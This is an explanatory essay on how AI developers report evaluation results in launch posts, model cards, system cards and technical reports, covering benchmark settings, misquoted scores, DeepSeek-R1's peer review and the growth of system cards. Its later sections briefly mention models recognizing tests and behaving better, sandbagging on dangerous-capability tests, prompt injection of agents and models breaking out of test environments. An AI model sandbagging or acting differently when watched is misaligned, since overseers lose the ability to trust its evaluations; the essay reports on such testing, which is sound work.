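# How Model Cards and Technical Reports Present AI Evaluation Results

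## The documents that accompany a model release

AI developers usually publish one or more documents when they release a model. These describe what the model is for, how it scored on standard tests and, for the most capable models, how dangerous the developer judges it to be. The four common kinds are the launch post, the model card, the system card and the technical report. The developer writes all four, and few people outside the company have tested the model by release day, so customers, journalists and officials get most of what they know about its abilities from the developer.

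### Four kinds of document

A launch post is the web page a company publishes on release day to announce a model to people who may use or buy it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, has sections on professional documents, computer use, coding, pricing, cybersecurity and safety. Launch posts present test results in a table that compares the new model's scores with those of other models, or as bare figures in the text. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post for an earlier flagship, gives scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles, without explaining how OpenAI ran either test. Part of a launch now happens on social media. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, its developer account on X posted the model's speed and price, and another account posted a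 table of fourteen benchmarks thirty seconds later, as Vonk recounts in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026).

A system card is a longer document that covers the model, its safeguards, the tests for dangerous abilities and the decision to release. Its readers are mostly safety researchers, government bodies and specialist writers. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on launch day, and its table of contents is mostly biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, the model's ability to improve AI systems, and safeguards. Anthropic includes general ability scores in the same document but places them late. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, they begin on page 251. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, also starts with weapons and automated AI research and leaves the benchmark scores for later. People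 read these documents closely. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through the following card chapter by chapter within two days of the launch.

System cards also change after release. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card twice in its first month. Several charts had the wrong model name, and the description of one test included a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it produced the published scores.

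The model card is the short form of release document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) is a current example, written for developers and businesses that use the model. Its score table compares the model with two older Google models and three from other companies on thirteen benchmarks. The testing method is on a separate web page, and the architecture, training data and known limitations are in the card for an older model, Gemini 3 Flash. The names of the documents overlap in practice. This card also contains a brief assessment of dangerous capabilities, which other companies would put in a system card. "Model card" also refers to a model's description page on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share models.

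A technical report looks like a scientific paper, with authors, methods and results, but the developer publishes it without outside peer review. Its main audience is other researchers. It tends to include more detail than the other documents on how the developer built the model, and it often has a separate table of results for each kind of ability. It may come out on release day or later.

### The vocabulary of a score

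Suppose a developer tests a new model on 200 programming tasks and the model solves 140 of them. The tasks and the rule for deciding what counts as solved make up a benchmark. The model's score is 140 out of 200, or 70%. If that is the only figure in the main table, it is the headline score.

A language model on its own only produces text. To work on a programming task, it needs software called a harness, which passes it the instructions, runs its commands, keeps track of earlier steps and stops it when time runs out. The same model might solve 125 tasks with one harness and 150 with another. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Google DeepMind reported 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in a row labeled "Terminus-2 harness". Anthropic reported 83.4% for the same model on the same benchmark, using OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI. Other settings may also have differed, but a reader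 who saw only one of the tables would have no reason to suspect a gap of about five points.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Developers offer levels such as low, high and max. A hypothetical model might solve 110 tasks at low effort and 140 at high effort, but the high-effort run would cost several times as much.

The 70% is a pass@1 score if it measures success in one attempt. Developers often repeat the test to reduce the effect of chance. Five attempts at each of the 200 tasks make 1,000 trials, and 700 successes still give a pass@1 of 70%. If the developer instead counts a task as solved when any of its five attempts succeeds, the score is pass@5, which is usually higher.

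A score is self-reported if the company that made the model publishes it, and outside if the benchmark's owner runs the test and publishes the result. For example, Mercor, which owns the software engineering benchmark APEX-SWE, ran Claude Fable 5 on it and reported 65.5% pass@1, plus or minus 6.2 points, in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

If a comparison table shows the released model solving 140 of 200 tasks (70%) and another developer's model solving 132 (66%), most people will see a lead of four points. How much of that lead is due to the model depends on whether both models were run with the same harness, a comparable effort setting and the same number of attempts.

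### One number on its way to the news

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks. For the June 2026 release, Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on each task five times, for a total of 445 trials, at high effort with the mini-SWE-agent harness. The average score was 88.0%.

Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of partners and sold the public Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safety filters. When a filter fires, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over, which is called a fallback. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, with fallbacks in 20.9% of its trials.

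The system card's summary table lists both figures in separate columns. Its caption gives maximum effort as the standard setting "unless otherwise noted", but the section on this benchmark, two pages later, gives high effort. A reader who stops at the table will have the correct score but assume it was obtained at maximum effort.

Anthropic published the comparison table in its launch post as an image. According to a review by Pickaxe, the table shows the higher of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scores. If so, the Terminal-Bench figure would be 88.0%, the score of the restricted model. In the text of the post, Anthropic calls Fable 5 "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks".

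The press then repeated both the phrase and the number. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Fable 5 brings Mythos to the masses* quoted the phrase in its headline. CodingFleet's review of the model gave 88.0% as Fable 5's own score and calculated a lead of 4.6 points over GPT-5.5. With the 84.3% that Anthropic measured for Fable 5, the lead is 0.9 points. R&D World (2026) kept the two models in separate columns and explained the fallback. CodingFleet cited the launch announcement and R&D World cited the system card, which probably accounts for the difference.

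The later releases follow a similar pattern. Vonk noticed that the cybersecurity and biology scores in the Fable column of Fable 5.2's launch table belong to Mythos 5.2. A week later OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI推出GPT-6.2 Astra和Sol* (2026), put the win and the cost in its headline. Only the body mentions OpenAI's caveat that Fable 5.2's score excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model.

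### The model card as Mitchell and colleagues proposed it

The short model card began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which recommended that a record of one to two pages accompany every released model. Most of its authors worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. It addressed systems that worked well on average but badly for some people. Commercial face recognition software, for example, had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Users had discovered faults like this only after companies deployed the systems.

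The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Four of them cover what a developer should report about testing. The developer lists under "factors" whatever could change the model's performance, including the groups of people in the data, the type of camera or microphone, and surroundings such as dim light. In the metrics section, it explains which measures it chose and why, where it set the threshold between a yes and a no, and how it estimated uncertainty, for instance from the average of five runs. In the evaluation data section, it names the test sets and explains why it chose them. Mitchell and colleagues wanted these to include public test sets that third parties could use.

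The quantitative analyses then report the results for each group and condition separately, with confidence intervals (ranges that show how far chance could have moved a figure) where possible. They also cover combinations of groups. To explain why combinations matter, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" cites a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination against Black women because the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men.

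One of the two sample cards documents a program that detects smiles in photographs. It gives four error rates, broken down by age and gender, each with a 95% confidence interval. The program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men than among women. A single accuracy figure would not have shown either problem. The other card compares two versions of a filter for abusive comments and shows that the first version performed badly on text with words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

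A frontier developer's document today is organized differently. The Fable 5 system card is more than 300 pages long, and its summary table covers about twenty benchmarks and six models. The table divides the results mostly by type of task, such as coding, mathematics or office work. The card also includes results by group, in a bias test and scores by language, but they are a small part of it. The sample cards from 2018 had no columns for rival models, but they named the type of model and its training data. By contrast, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Mitchell and colleagues allowed companies to hold back proprietary details but still asked for basic facts about the model and its data.

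Some of the mismatch comes from the template. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, point out that the original guidance is older than today's general-purpose models. It has no instruction to link each ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric, and no dedicated place for safety tests. They propose a short new card that has both. When they filled one in from published information for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they had to enter "N.A" as the metric for six of eleven benchmarks and in every field for safety tests.

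Mitchell and colleagues argued that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubted that standards would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading results, and they wanted outside audits to accompany the cards.

### Why readers depend on the developer's figures

An outsider can try to check a score by running the test again, but this is expensive. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives an average cost of $26.54 per task for Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, and a total of 275 million output tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill text). At the list price of $40 per million, the output costs about $11,000, before any charge for the 28.3 billion input tokens.

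Outsiders cannot reproduce some scores, however much they spend. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could rerun the evaluation that gave Mythos 5 its 88.0%. Even Fable 5 was unavailable for a time after its launch, because Anthropic suspended access to both models. The Fable 5 card also reports results on RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level mathematics problems. The longest problems in GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over very long inputs, exceed the input limit that Anthropic sets for customers, and Anthropic acknowledges that customers cannot reproduce those results.

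Outside testers provide a partial check. Cursor, a maker of programming software, ran Fable 5 on its own benchmark, and Anthropic reprinted the result in the system card. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported a new high score on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific research work. The same day, Artificial Analysis (2026) published its own results for the new models Astra and Fable 5.2, and it also ranked Astra first on that test, but second to Fable 5.2 overall. To produce results this early, testers generally need access before the public has it. Mercor tested Fable 5 before its launch, when only Anthropic could have given it access.

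## From peer-reviewed papers to reports published by the developer

Developers introduced the first large language models to the public in research papers, which other scientists reviewed before a conference accepted them. Since 2023, leading developers have mostly skipped peer review for their main models. They now decide how much to tell readers about a test, and no outside editor can delay publication until they answer a question.

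### Conference papers before GPT-4

*Attention Is All You Need*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2017, introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. The eight researchers who wrote it, most of them at Google, reported the model's size, its training data, the hardware and training time, and the settings behind the translation scores. Google's paper on BERT, a model for tasks such as classifying text and answering questions about it, followed at another conference, NAACL, in 2019. The researchers named both text collections used for training. They also removed parts of their method one at a time and reported how far the scores fell, to show how much each part contributed.

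OpenAI presented GPT-3 at NeurIPS in December 2020. Its researchers reported that the model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and listed the sources of the training text. They also wrote at length about contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. They had tried to remove these overlaps, but they disclosed that a bug had left some in and estimated how much this affected the benchmark results.

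Even then, review came too late to affect the release. OpenAI had put the GPT-3 paper online in May 2020 and opened the model to selected customers in June. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with a web post and no paper of its own.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 and what it still reported

OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023, when it launched the model. It disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer trained to predict text, using public and licensed data, and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It gave no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more with additional third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of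 openness.

Outsiders tried to guess the details that OpenAI had left out about GPT-4. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) complains that almost all the details needed to understand the architecture were missing, and uses one of OpenAI's charts to estimate that the model had roughly 17 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size would have taken about 28 trillion tokens of text, twenty times the largest dataset reported. An estimate that far from known practice is weak evidence about GPT-4, but readers had little other information.

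Neither of OpenAI's reasons applies strongly to test settings, which reveal little about how to build a model. OpenAI reported many of these settings. For each standard benchmark, it listed how many worked examples GPT-4's prompt contained, and for all but one benchmark it also listed the number for the best competing language model.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Best outside language model |
|---|---|---|
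| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 86.4%, 5 examples | 70.7%, 5 examples |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science) | 96.3%, 25 examples | 85.2%, 8 examples |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 67.0%, no examples | 26.2%, no examples |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9, 3 examples | 70.8, 1 example |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 92.0%, 5 examples | 58.8%, 8 examples |

The settings do not always match, but a reader can see where they differ. OpenAI also added a column for the best systems of any kind, including those tuned for a single benchmark. One of these scored 88.4 on DROP, higher than GPT-4.

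The GSM-8K score has an asterisk because OpenAI included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI also accidentally included parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, and left those results out of the report. For the human exams in the main table, it used one set of exams to choose its prompts and reported scores on another. It also scored each exam a second time without the questions that appeared in GPT-4's training data, and published the lower of the two scores. OpenAI reported some unflattering results, including a ranking below the fifth percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and a score of 30 out of 150 on AMC 10, a school mathematics competition.

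A careful reviewer might still have objected to the report's best-known claim, that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez traced that figure to data from February sittings, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July. He estimated that the same performance would rank below the 69th percentile of July candidates overall and at about the 48th on the essays.

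### Other developers up to 2026

Google followed within two months. In its May 2023 technical report on PaLM 2, it withheld the model's size and the details of its architecture. It had described the original PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in a 2022 paper that later passed review at the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Since PaLM 2, Google has documented its Gemini models in technical reports and short model cards. Anthropic has published many papers on its research methods, but it has described the Claude models in model cards and, later, system cards.

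Meta and the Chinese laboratories disclosed more about how they built their models. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gave the size of the largest version, 405 billion parameters, and the amount of training text, about 15 trillion tokens. For Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta published a launch post and a model card but no comparable report. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed the parameters, training tokens and processor hours for its V3 model in December 2024. Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, issued technical reports for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 in 2025. All these companies let anyone download the models, so outsiders could have found the sizes without the reports. The companies published their reports without waiting for peer review, but the reports are often more useful to other researchers than a reviewed paper on a closed model would be.

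By 2026, developers normally published a model's report on launch day, as with the GPT-6.2 system card, so journals had no time to review the report first.

There are few hard numbers on how much frontier work passes peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes DeepSeek's R1, which appeared in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. *Nature*'s editors wrote at the time that none of the most widely used models had faced independent review in a research journal. Both statements should be read narrowly, because GPT-3 went through conference review and PaLM went through a journal. They support the claim that review had become rare among the leading chatbots. But neither is based on a count over a fixed list of models, so they can't be used to work out the share of models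 reviewed or how fast it fell.

### What a reviewer can change in an evaluation section

When a journal receives a manuscript, an editor sends it to several outside specialists, who each write a report with questions and objections. The authors reply point by point, often after running new tests, and submit a revised text. The reviewers may then object again. The editor can refuse to publish until the answers are good enough, which gives the authors a reason to answer that they would not have if the same question came up on social media.

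The simplest request a reviewer can make is for a missing setting. R1's preprint, the version that DeepSeek (2025) posted online before review, shows how much a setting can change a score. R1-Zero, one of the two models it covers, was tested on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high school mathematics competition. It scored 71.0% on pass@1, which grades single answers, and 86.7% with majority voting, in which the model answers each problem 64 times and only the most common answer counts. DeepSeek labeled both figures. If it had not, a reviewer would have needed to ask which method it had used and whether the rivals' scores came from the same one.

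Reviewers can also ask about contamination, including whether the authors searched the training data for test questions and how closely a passage had to match one before they deleted it. Such a search can miss reworded questions, so a reviewer may also ask for results on a test that had not been published when training ended.

Reviewers also often ask for a control, a comparison that rules out other explanations for a result. DeepSeek claimed that a small model learns more from R1's reasoning than from reinforcement learning of its own. To support this, it trained a single base model, Qwen2.5-32B, both ways, and the version that learned from R1 did better. If DeepSeek had used a different base model for each method, a reviewer could have objected that one of them was stronger to begin with.

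Finally, reviewers can make authors soften a claim. DeepSeek wrote in the preprint that R1-Zero surpassed an early version of OpenAI's o1 when both used majority voting. The scores were 86.7% and 83.3%, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test. In single attempts, the OpenAI model led 74.4% to 71.0%, and it also led on three of the other four benchmarks in the table. DeepSeek could fairly have described R1-Zero as comparable to the OpenAI model on some tests.

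### The review of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek posted the preprint in January 2025 and submitted the work to *Nature* in February. Eight specialists reviewed it. The journal accepted the paper in July and published it on September 17 with the reviewers' reports and DeepSeek's replies. According to UKSG's *Transparent peer review to be extended to all of Nature's research papers* (2025), *Nature* publishes these files automatically only for papers submitted from June 16, 2025. Before that, authors had to opt in, so DeepSeek chose to make its file public.

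According to *Nature*'s editorial on the paper, the referees asked whether R1 could have seen benchmark questions during training. DeepSeek responded that it had deleted any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that this method does not catch paraphrases. It also added results on benchmarks released after the model, which are stronger evidence because they do not depend on how well the filter worked.

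The preprint's table of contents also lists no section on safety, although anyone could download R1 and modify it. The referees pointed out that DeepSeek had not estimated how easily someone could build an unsafe system from the model. DeepSeek then added a description of its safety tests and a comparison with rival models. It rated R1's safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when a separate system filters the conversations.

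The reviewers also objected to how DeepSeek wrote about the model. In the preprint, DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in which R1-Zero stopped partway through an equation and started again, and said this let the researchers witness "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". Scientific American reports that DeepSeek cut back such humanizing descriptions and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data. DeepSeek kept the phrase "aha moment" in the published paper but linked it to a sudden rise in how often the model wrote "wait".

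R1-Zero's score also changed. A Nature Asia press release gives 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1 on a mathematics benchmark. The preprint gives the same AIME 2024 score for R1, but only 71.0% for R1-Zero. Anyone quoting an R1-Zero score therefore has to specify which version of the paper it comes from. The press release does not explain the rise of almost seven points, and it would be wrong to credit the reviewers without evidence.

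The review left some questions open, including whether R1 had learned from the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that it had not copied reasoning examples from them, but that the web pages in its base model's training data included some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure of this. He found the denial plausible, partly because other laboratories had obtained strong results with DeepSeek's method outside the review.

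Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review, so that others could verify and improve its algorithms. He also thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models. Review had not settled whether the model's written "reasoning" reflects how it reaches an answer.

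*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, was more critical. It questions the paper's claims of innovation and low cost, as well as its peer review, and calls for mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits. The complaint about data has some support. In December 2025, three months after the paper's publication, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scored the company 0 on disclosure of how it acquires its training data. DeepSeek had said that the base model learned only from "plain web pages and e-books", and that it used both public and licensed data. These statements describe the kind of text used but give very little information about how the company obtained it.

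### The case against waiting for review

Developers' practical objection to peer review is that it takes too long. About eight months passed between R1's preprint and its publication in *Nature*. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists two more releases in the eight months after GPT-4: GPT-4V, which could read images, and GPT-4 Turbo, an upgrade. The pace has not slowed since. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and two newer versions by the end of November. A review of Fable 5 as long as R1's would have ended after many customers had switched to a newer version.

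DeepSeek avoided the delay by releasing the model first and submitting the paper afterwards. This takes little of a developer's time and gives later readers a better document, but it does not help the people who have to judge a model in its first weeks. In January 2025, before *Nature* had received the manuscript, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, largely because investors were reacting to DeepSeek's models.

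Closed models are harder to review. Anyone can download R1 and rerun the tests, but reviewers of a closed model depend on the developer for access. *Nature*'s editors reply that review can still work, and cite the paper the journal published in 2023 on Google's proprietary medical language model. Reviewers of such a paper can question the test design, ask for controls and challenge the conclusions, but they may be unable to confirm the scores. In May 2024, *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of molecules. One of the reviewers, Roland Dunbrack, complained that he had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and Google DeepMind released the code that November. A journal could make access for reviewers a condition of publication, but it would then have to be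 willing to reject a famous paper.

The public arguably now does some of the reviewers' work, and does it faster, as in Mowshowitz's two-day reading of the Fable 5.2 card and Artificial Analysis's launch-day scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. Thousands of people will try a popular model in its first week, and they may find faults that eight reviewers would miss. But they have only what the developer releases, so they can run a new benchmark on a public model but cannot search its training data for the questions. For R1, DeepSeek provided an account of that search after the referees asked for it.

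## How the system card grew from 2022 to 2026

While peer review of flagship models became rare, the documents developers published themselves grew much longer. In four years, the system card went from a web page about an image generator to a file of more than 300 pages. Most of the growth came from tests of risk and behavior. General ability scores take up less than a fifth of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.

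### From Instagram's feed to GPT-4

Meta used the term "system card" in February 2022 for a pilot document on how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed. Meta described the whole system because many models contribute to that ranking, and a model card for one of them would have been little help to people who wanted to know why they saw a particular post.

OpenAI adopted the term "system card" in April 2022 for DALL-E 2, which generates images from text. The card was a single web page that covered the model as well as the access rules, the prompt filters and the monitoring for abuse. OpenAI had asked outside experts to look for harmful uses and biases, a practice called red teaming. The page mostly described problems and included few measurements. For example, OpenAI reported that the prompt "lawyer" produced mostly images of white men in Western dress.

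The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 was about 60 pages long and still relied heavily on examples. OpenAI printed harmful prompts with answers from an early version and the launch version of the model side by side. Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* and credited this one with candor. In the card, OpenAI warned that some safeguards were limited and brittle, and that the examples did not show the full range of possible harms.

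By August 2024, when it published the GPT-4o card, OpenAI was also giving ratings. The card rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium because the model's highest category rating was medium, for persuasion. A rating is quicker to read than pages of examples, but Samadi points out that readers may remember the rating and forget the test behind it.

### The long cards of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic first used the name "system card" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. That card had a little over 40 pages. Three months later, the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 124 pages by Samadi's count. Anthropic's cards have since more than doubled in length again.

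Google divides the material among several documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, it published a short model card, a report on severe risks and a supplement on testing methods. It did something similar for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The blog post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's approach, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detail.

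Meta now calls its document a Safety & Preparedness Report. Samadi found the report for Meta's Muse Spark model to be the most expansive single document of the eight. Elon Musk's company xAI was the last to start publishing long documents. It had published short cards for some earlier models, but *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

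| Document | Date | Length | Main sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | One web page | Access rules and filters, red teaming, explicit content, bias, misuse |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 60 pages | False statements, harmful content, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, economic effects, safeguards |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | About 30 pages | Risk identification, safety tests, risk ratings, outside assessments, effects on society |
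| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 40 pages | Harmful requests, child safety, bias, computer use, visible reasoning, severe risks |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 124 pages | Alignment, cheating on tasks, model welfare, weapons, autonomy, cybersecurity |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 245 pages | Severe risks, cybersecurity, alignment, model welfare, capabilities, staff impressions |
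| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 317 pages | Severe risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, agent safety, alignment, model welfare, capabilities |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 28,000 words | Harmful requests, robustness, health, alignment, monitoring, severe risks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | — | Safeguards, trusted access, severe risks, outside testing |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | — | Severe risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, agent safety, alignment, model welfare |
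| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | — | Internal use, severe risks, safeguards, robustness |

Page counts differ slightly between versions of the same file. People often describe the Mythos Preview card as 244 pages long, but the version with a corrections page has 245. Counts of 122 pages for the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 card and 319 for the Fable 5 card probably also come from other versions.

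System cards have grown unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-4o card was shorter than its GPT-4 card, and since then Anthropic's cards have grown much faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic's cards became more than seven times as long in the sixteen months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.

### What fills 317 pages

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview and Fable 5 cards nine weeks apart, and their contents lists show where the extra pages went.

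| Part of the card | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Front matter and introduction | 15 pages | 14 pages |
| Weapons, automated research and other severe risks | 31 | 42 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 12 |
| Harmful requests, bias and agent safety | 17 | 29 |
| Alignment | 91 | 119 |
| Model welfare | 39 | 34 |
| Capabilities | 15 | 56 |
| Staff impressions | 20 | None |
| Other appendices | 10 | 11 |
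| Total | 245 | 317 |

The chapter on capabilities grew the most, by 41 pages. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work, so few customers had to choose between it and a rival. It sold Fable 5 to the public, which probably explains the new sections on finance, legal work, health care and the life sciences. Many benchmarks still get very little space. The sections on three programming tests, FrontierSWE, ProgramBench and CursorBench, all begin on page 257.

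The longest chapter in both cards covers alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's Fable 5 card devotes 29 pages to evidence from general use and automated audits, another 29 to tests for particular faults, such as destructive actions and false statements, and 20 to the model's internal activity. The next 36 pages discuss whether readers can trust the rest of the assessment, given problems such as a model recognizing a test and behaving better than usual, or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers have to write more about their tests as models get better at recognizing them.

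OpenAI has added similar material. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 28 pages on monitorability, which is how well a developer can detect misconduct by reading the model's written reasoning.

### Why the cards grew

Developers' own risk policies account for much of the increase. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google with its Frontier Safety Framework. These policies define levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add protections, so the company needs to explain where a new model stands on each kind of danger. Anthropic must publish a discussion of any released model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, and it used the Mythos Preview card for this. The law now also requires some reporting of this kind.

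In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google devotes about ten pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alone. It describes how an attacker might use the model, compares the model with two sets of thresholds, reports further test results and findings from outside testers, and considers whether the model underperformed on purpose.

Outside testers also make the cards longer, because developers usually give each group its own section. The Fable 5 card has four sections on work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covering hacking ability, the strength of the safeguards, alignment and monitorability. Anthropic also describes work by METR, which tests how well models do long tasks, and Andon Labs, which has them run simulated businesses. For Mythos Preview, it commissioned an assessment from a clinical psychiatrist.

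Many tests became necessary only when companies began selling models as agents, which use tools and act on a person's behalf. Besides giving harmful answers as a chatbot can, an agent can delete files or send money. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The Fable 5 card has eleven pages on agent safety, and its alignment chapter contains more tests of agents. According to Mowshowitz's review, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 card adds sections on models that break out of a restricted test environment and on whether a model would publish harmful software packages.

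Model welfare is the newest large subject. Anthropic first included a welfare assessment in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic remains deeply uncertain whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally, but considers the question increasingly important. For Fable 5, it interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances, examined internal signals associated with emotions and measured which tasks the model preferred. The results fill 34 pages, plus about nine in an appendix.

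Developers also remove tests. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had saturated them. But removing a benchmark shortens a card by only a paragraph or a table row, while a new risk or outside tester usually adds a whole section.

### The word count by Free Systems

In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom of the newsletter Free Systems tried to fit the most useful parts of each release document onto a trading card. They collected 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words, which would take almost 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

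Campsie and colleagues also give an average of about 30,700 words for "the system cards in our collection", a group that apparently excludes the shorter model cards. The average for all 22 documents is about 21,600 words (476,000 divided by 22). Fifteen documents of 30,700 words would total 460,500, so the higher average can cover at most 15 of the 22. If it covers exactly 15, the other seven average only about 2,200 words each.

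Anthropic's long cards raise the average considerably. Campsie and colleagues identify GPT-6 Astra's card as OpenAI's longest in the collection, and the companion website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, lists it at 28,000 words. Every OpenAI card they counted is therefore below the average. The count predates the two appendices OpenAI added to the Astra card later that month, as well as the releases of Gemini 4, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2.

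### Changelogs and corrections

A changelog is a dated list of the changes a developer has made to a document since publishing it. Long cards need one because developers finish them in a hurry and usually find mistakes soon after launch.

Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card one day after releasing it. It removed a passage that attributed a quotation from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the new one. It revised its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, a group that studies AI welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. It also renamed a measure of general ability because readers could have confused the company's internal version with a public leaderboard.

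Anthropic first corrected the Fable 5 card two days after the launch. It fixed wrong model names on charts and changed a statement about Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. The card had originally said that Fable 5 did best at maximum effort, the most expensive setting, but the model had done best at high effort.

The same changelog describes a change in how Fable 5 handles requests related to building advanced language models. In the original card, Anthropic explained that it had limited the model's effectiveness on these requests and that the limits "will not be visible to the user". An outside tester could therefore have recorded a weak result without knowing that a safeguard had caused it. By June 11, Anthropic had switched to a visible method. Such requests now fall back to a Claude Opus model, and Anthropic's apps tell the user which model answered.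 The revised card describes the earlier safeguard only in connection with model welfare. The original wording survives in a comment on the forum Hacker News, where a reader had copied it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had six changelog entries within four weeks of publication. One corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because OpenAI had configured the original runs wrongly. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days. The entry gives neither the old scores nor the new ones, so a reader would need both versions of the card to see how much the scores changed.

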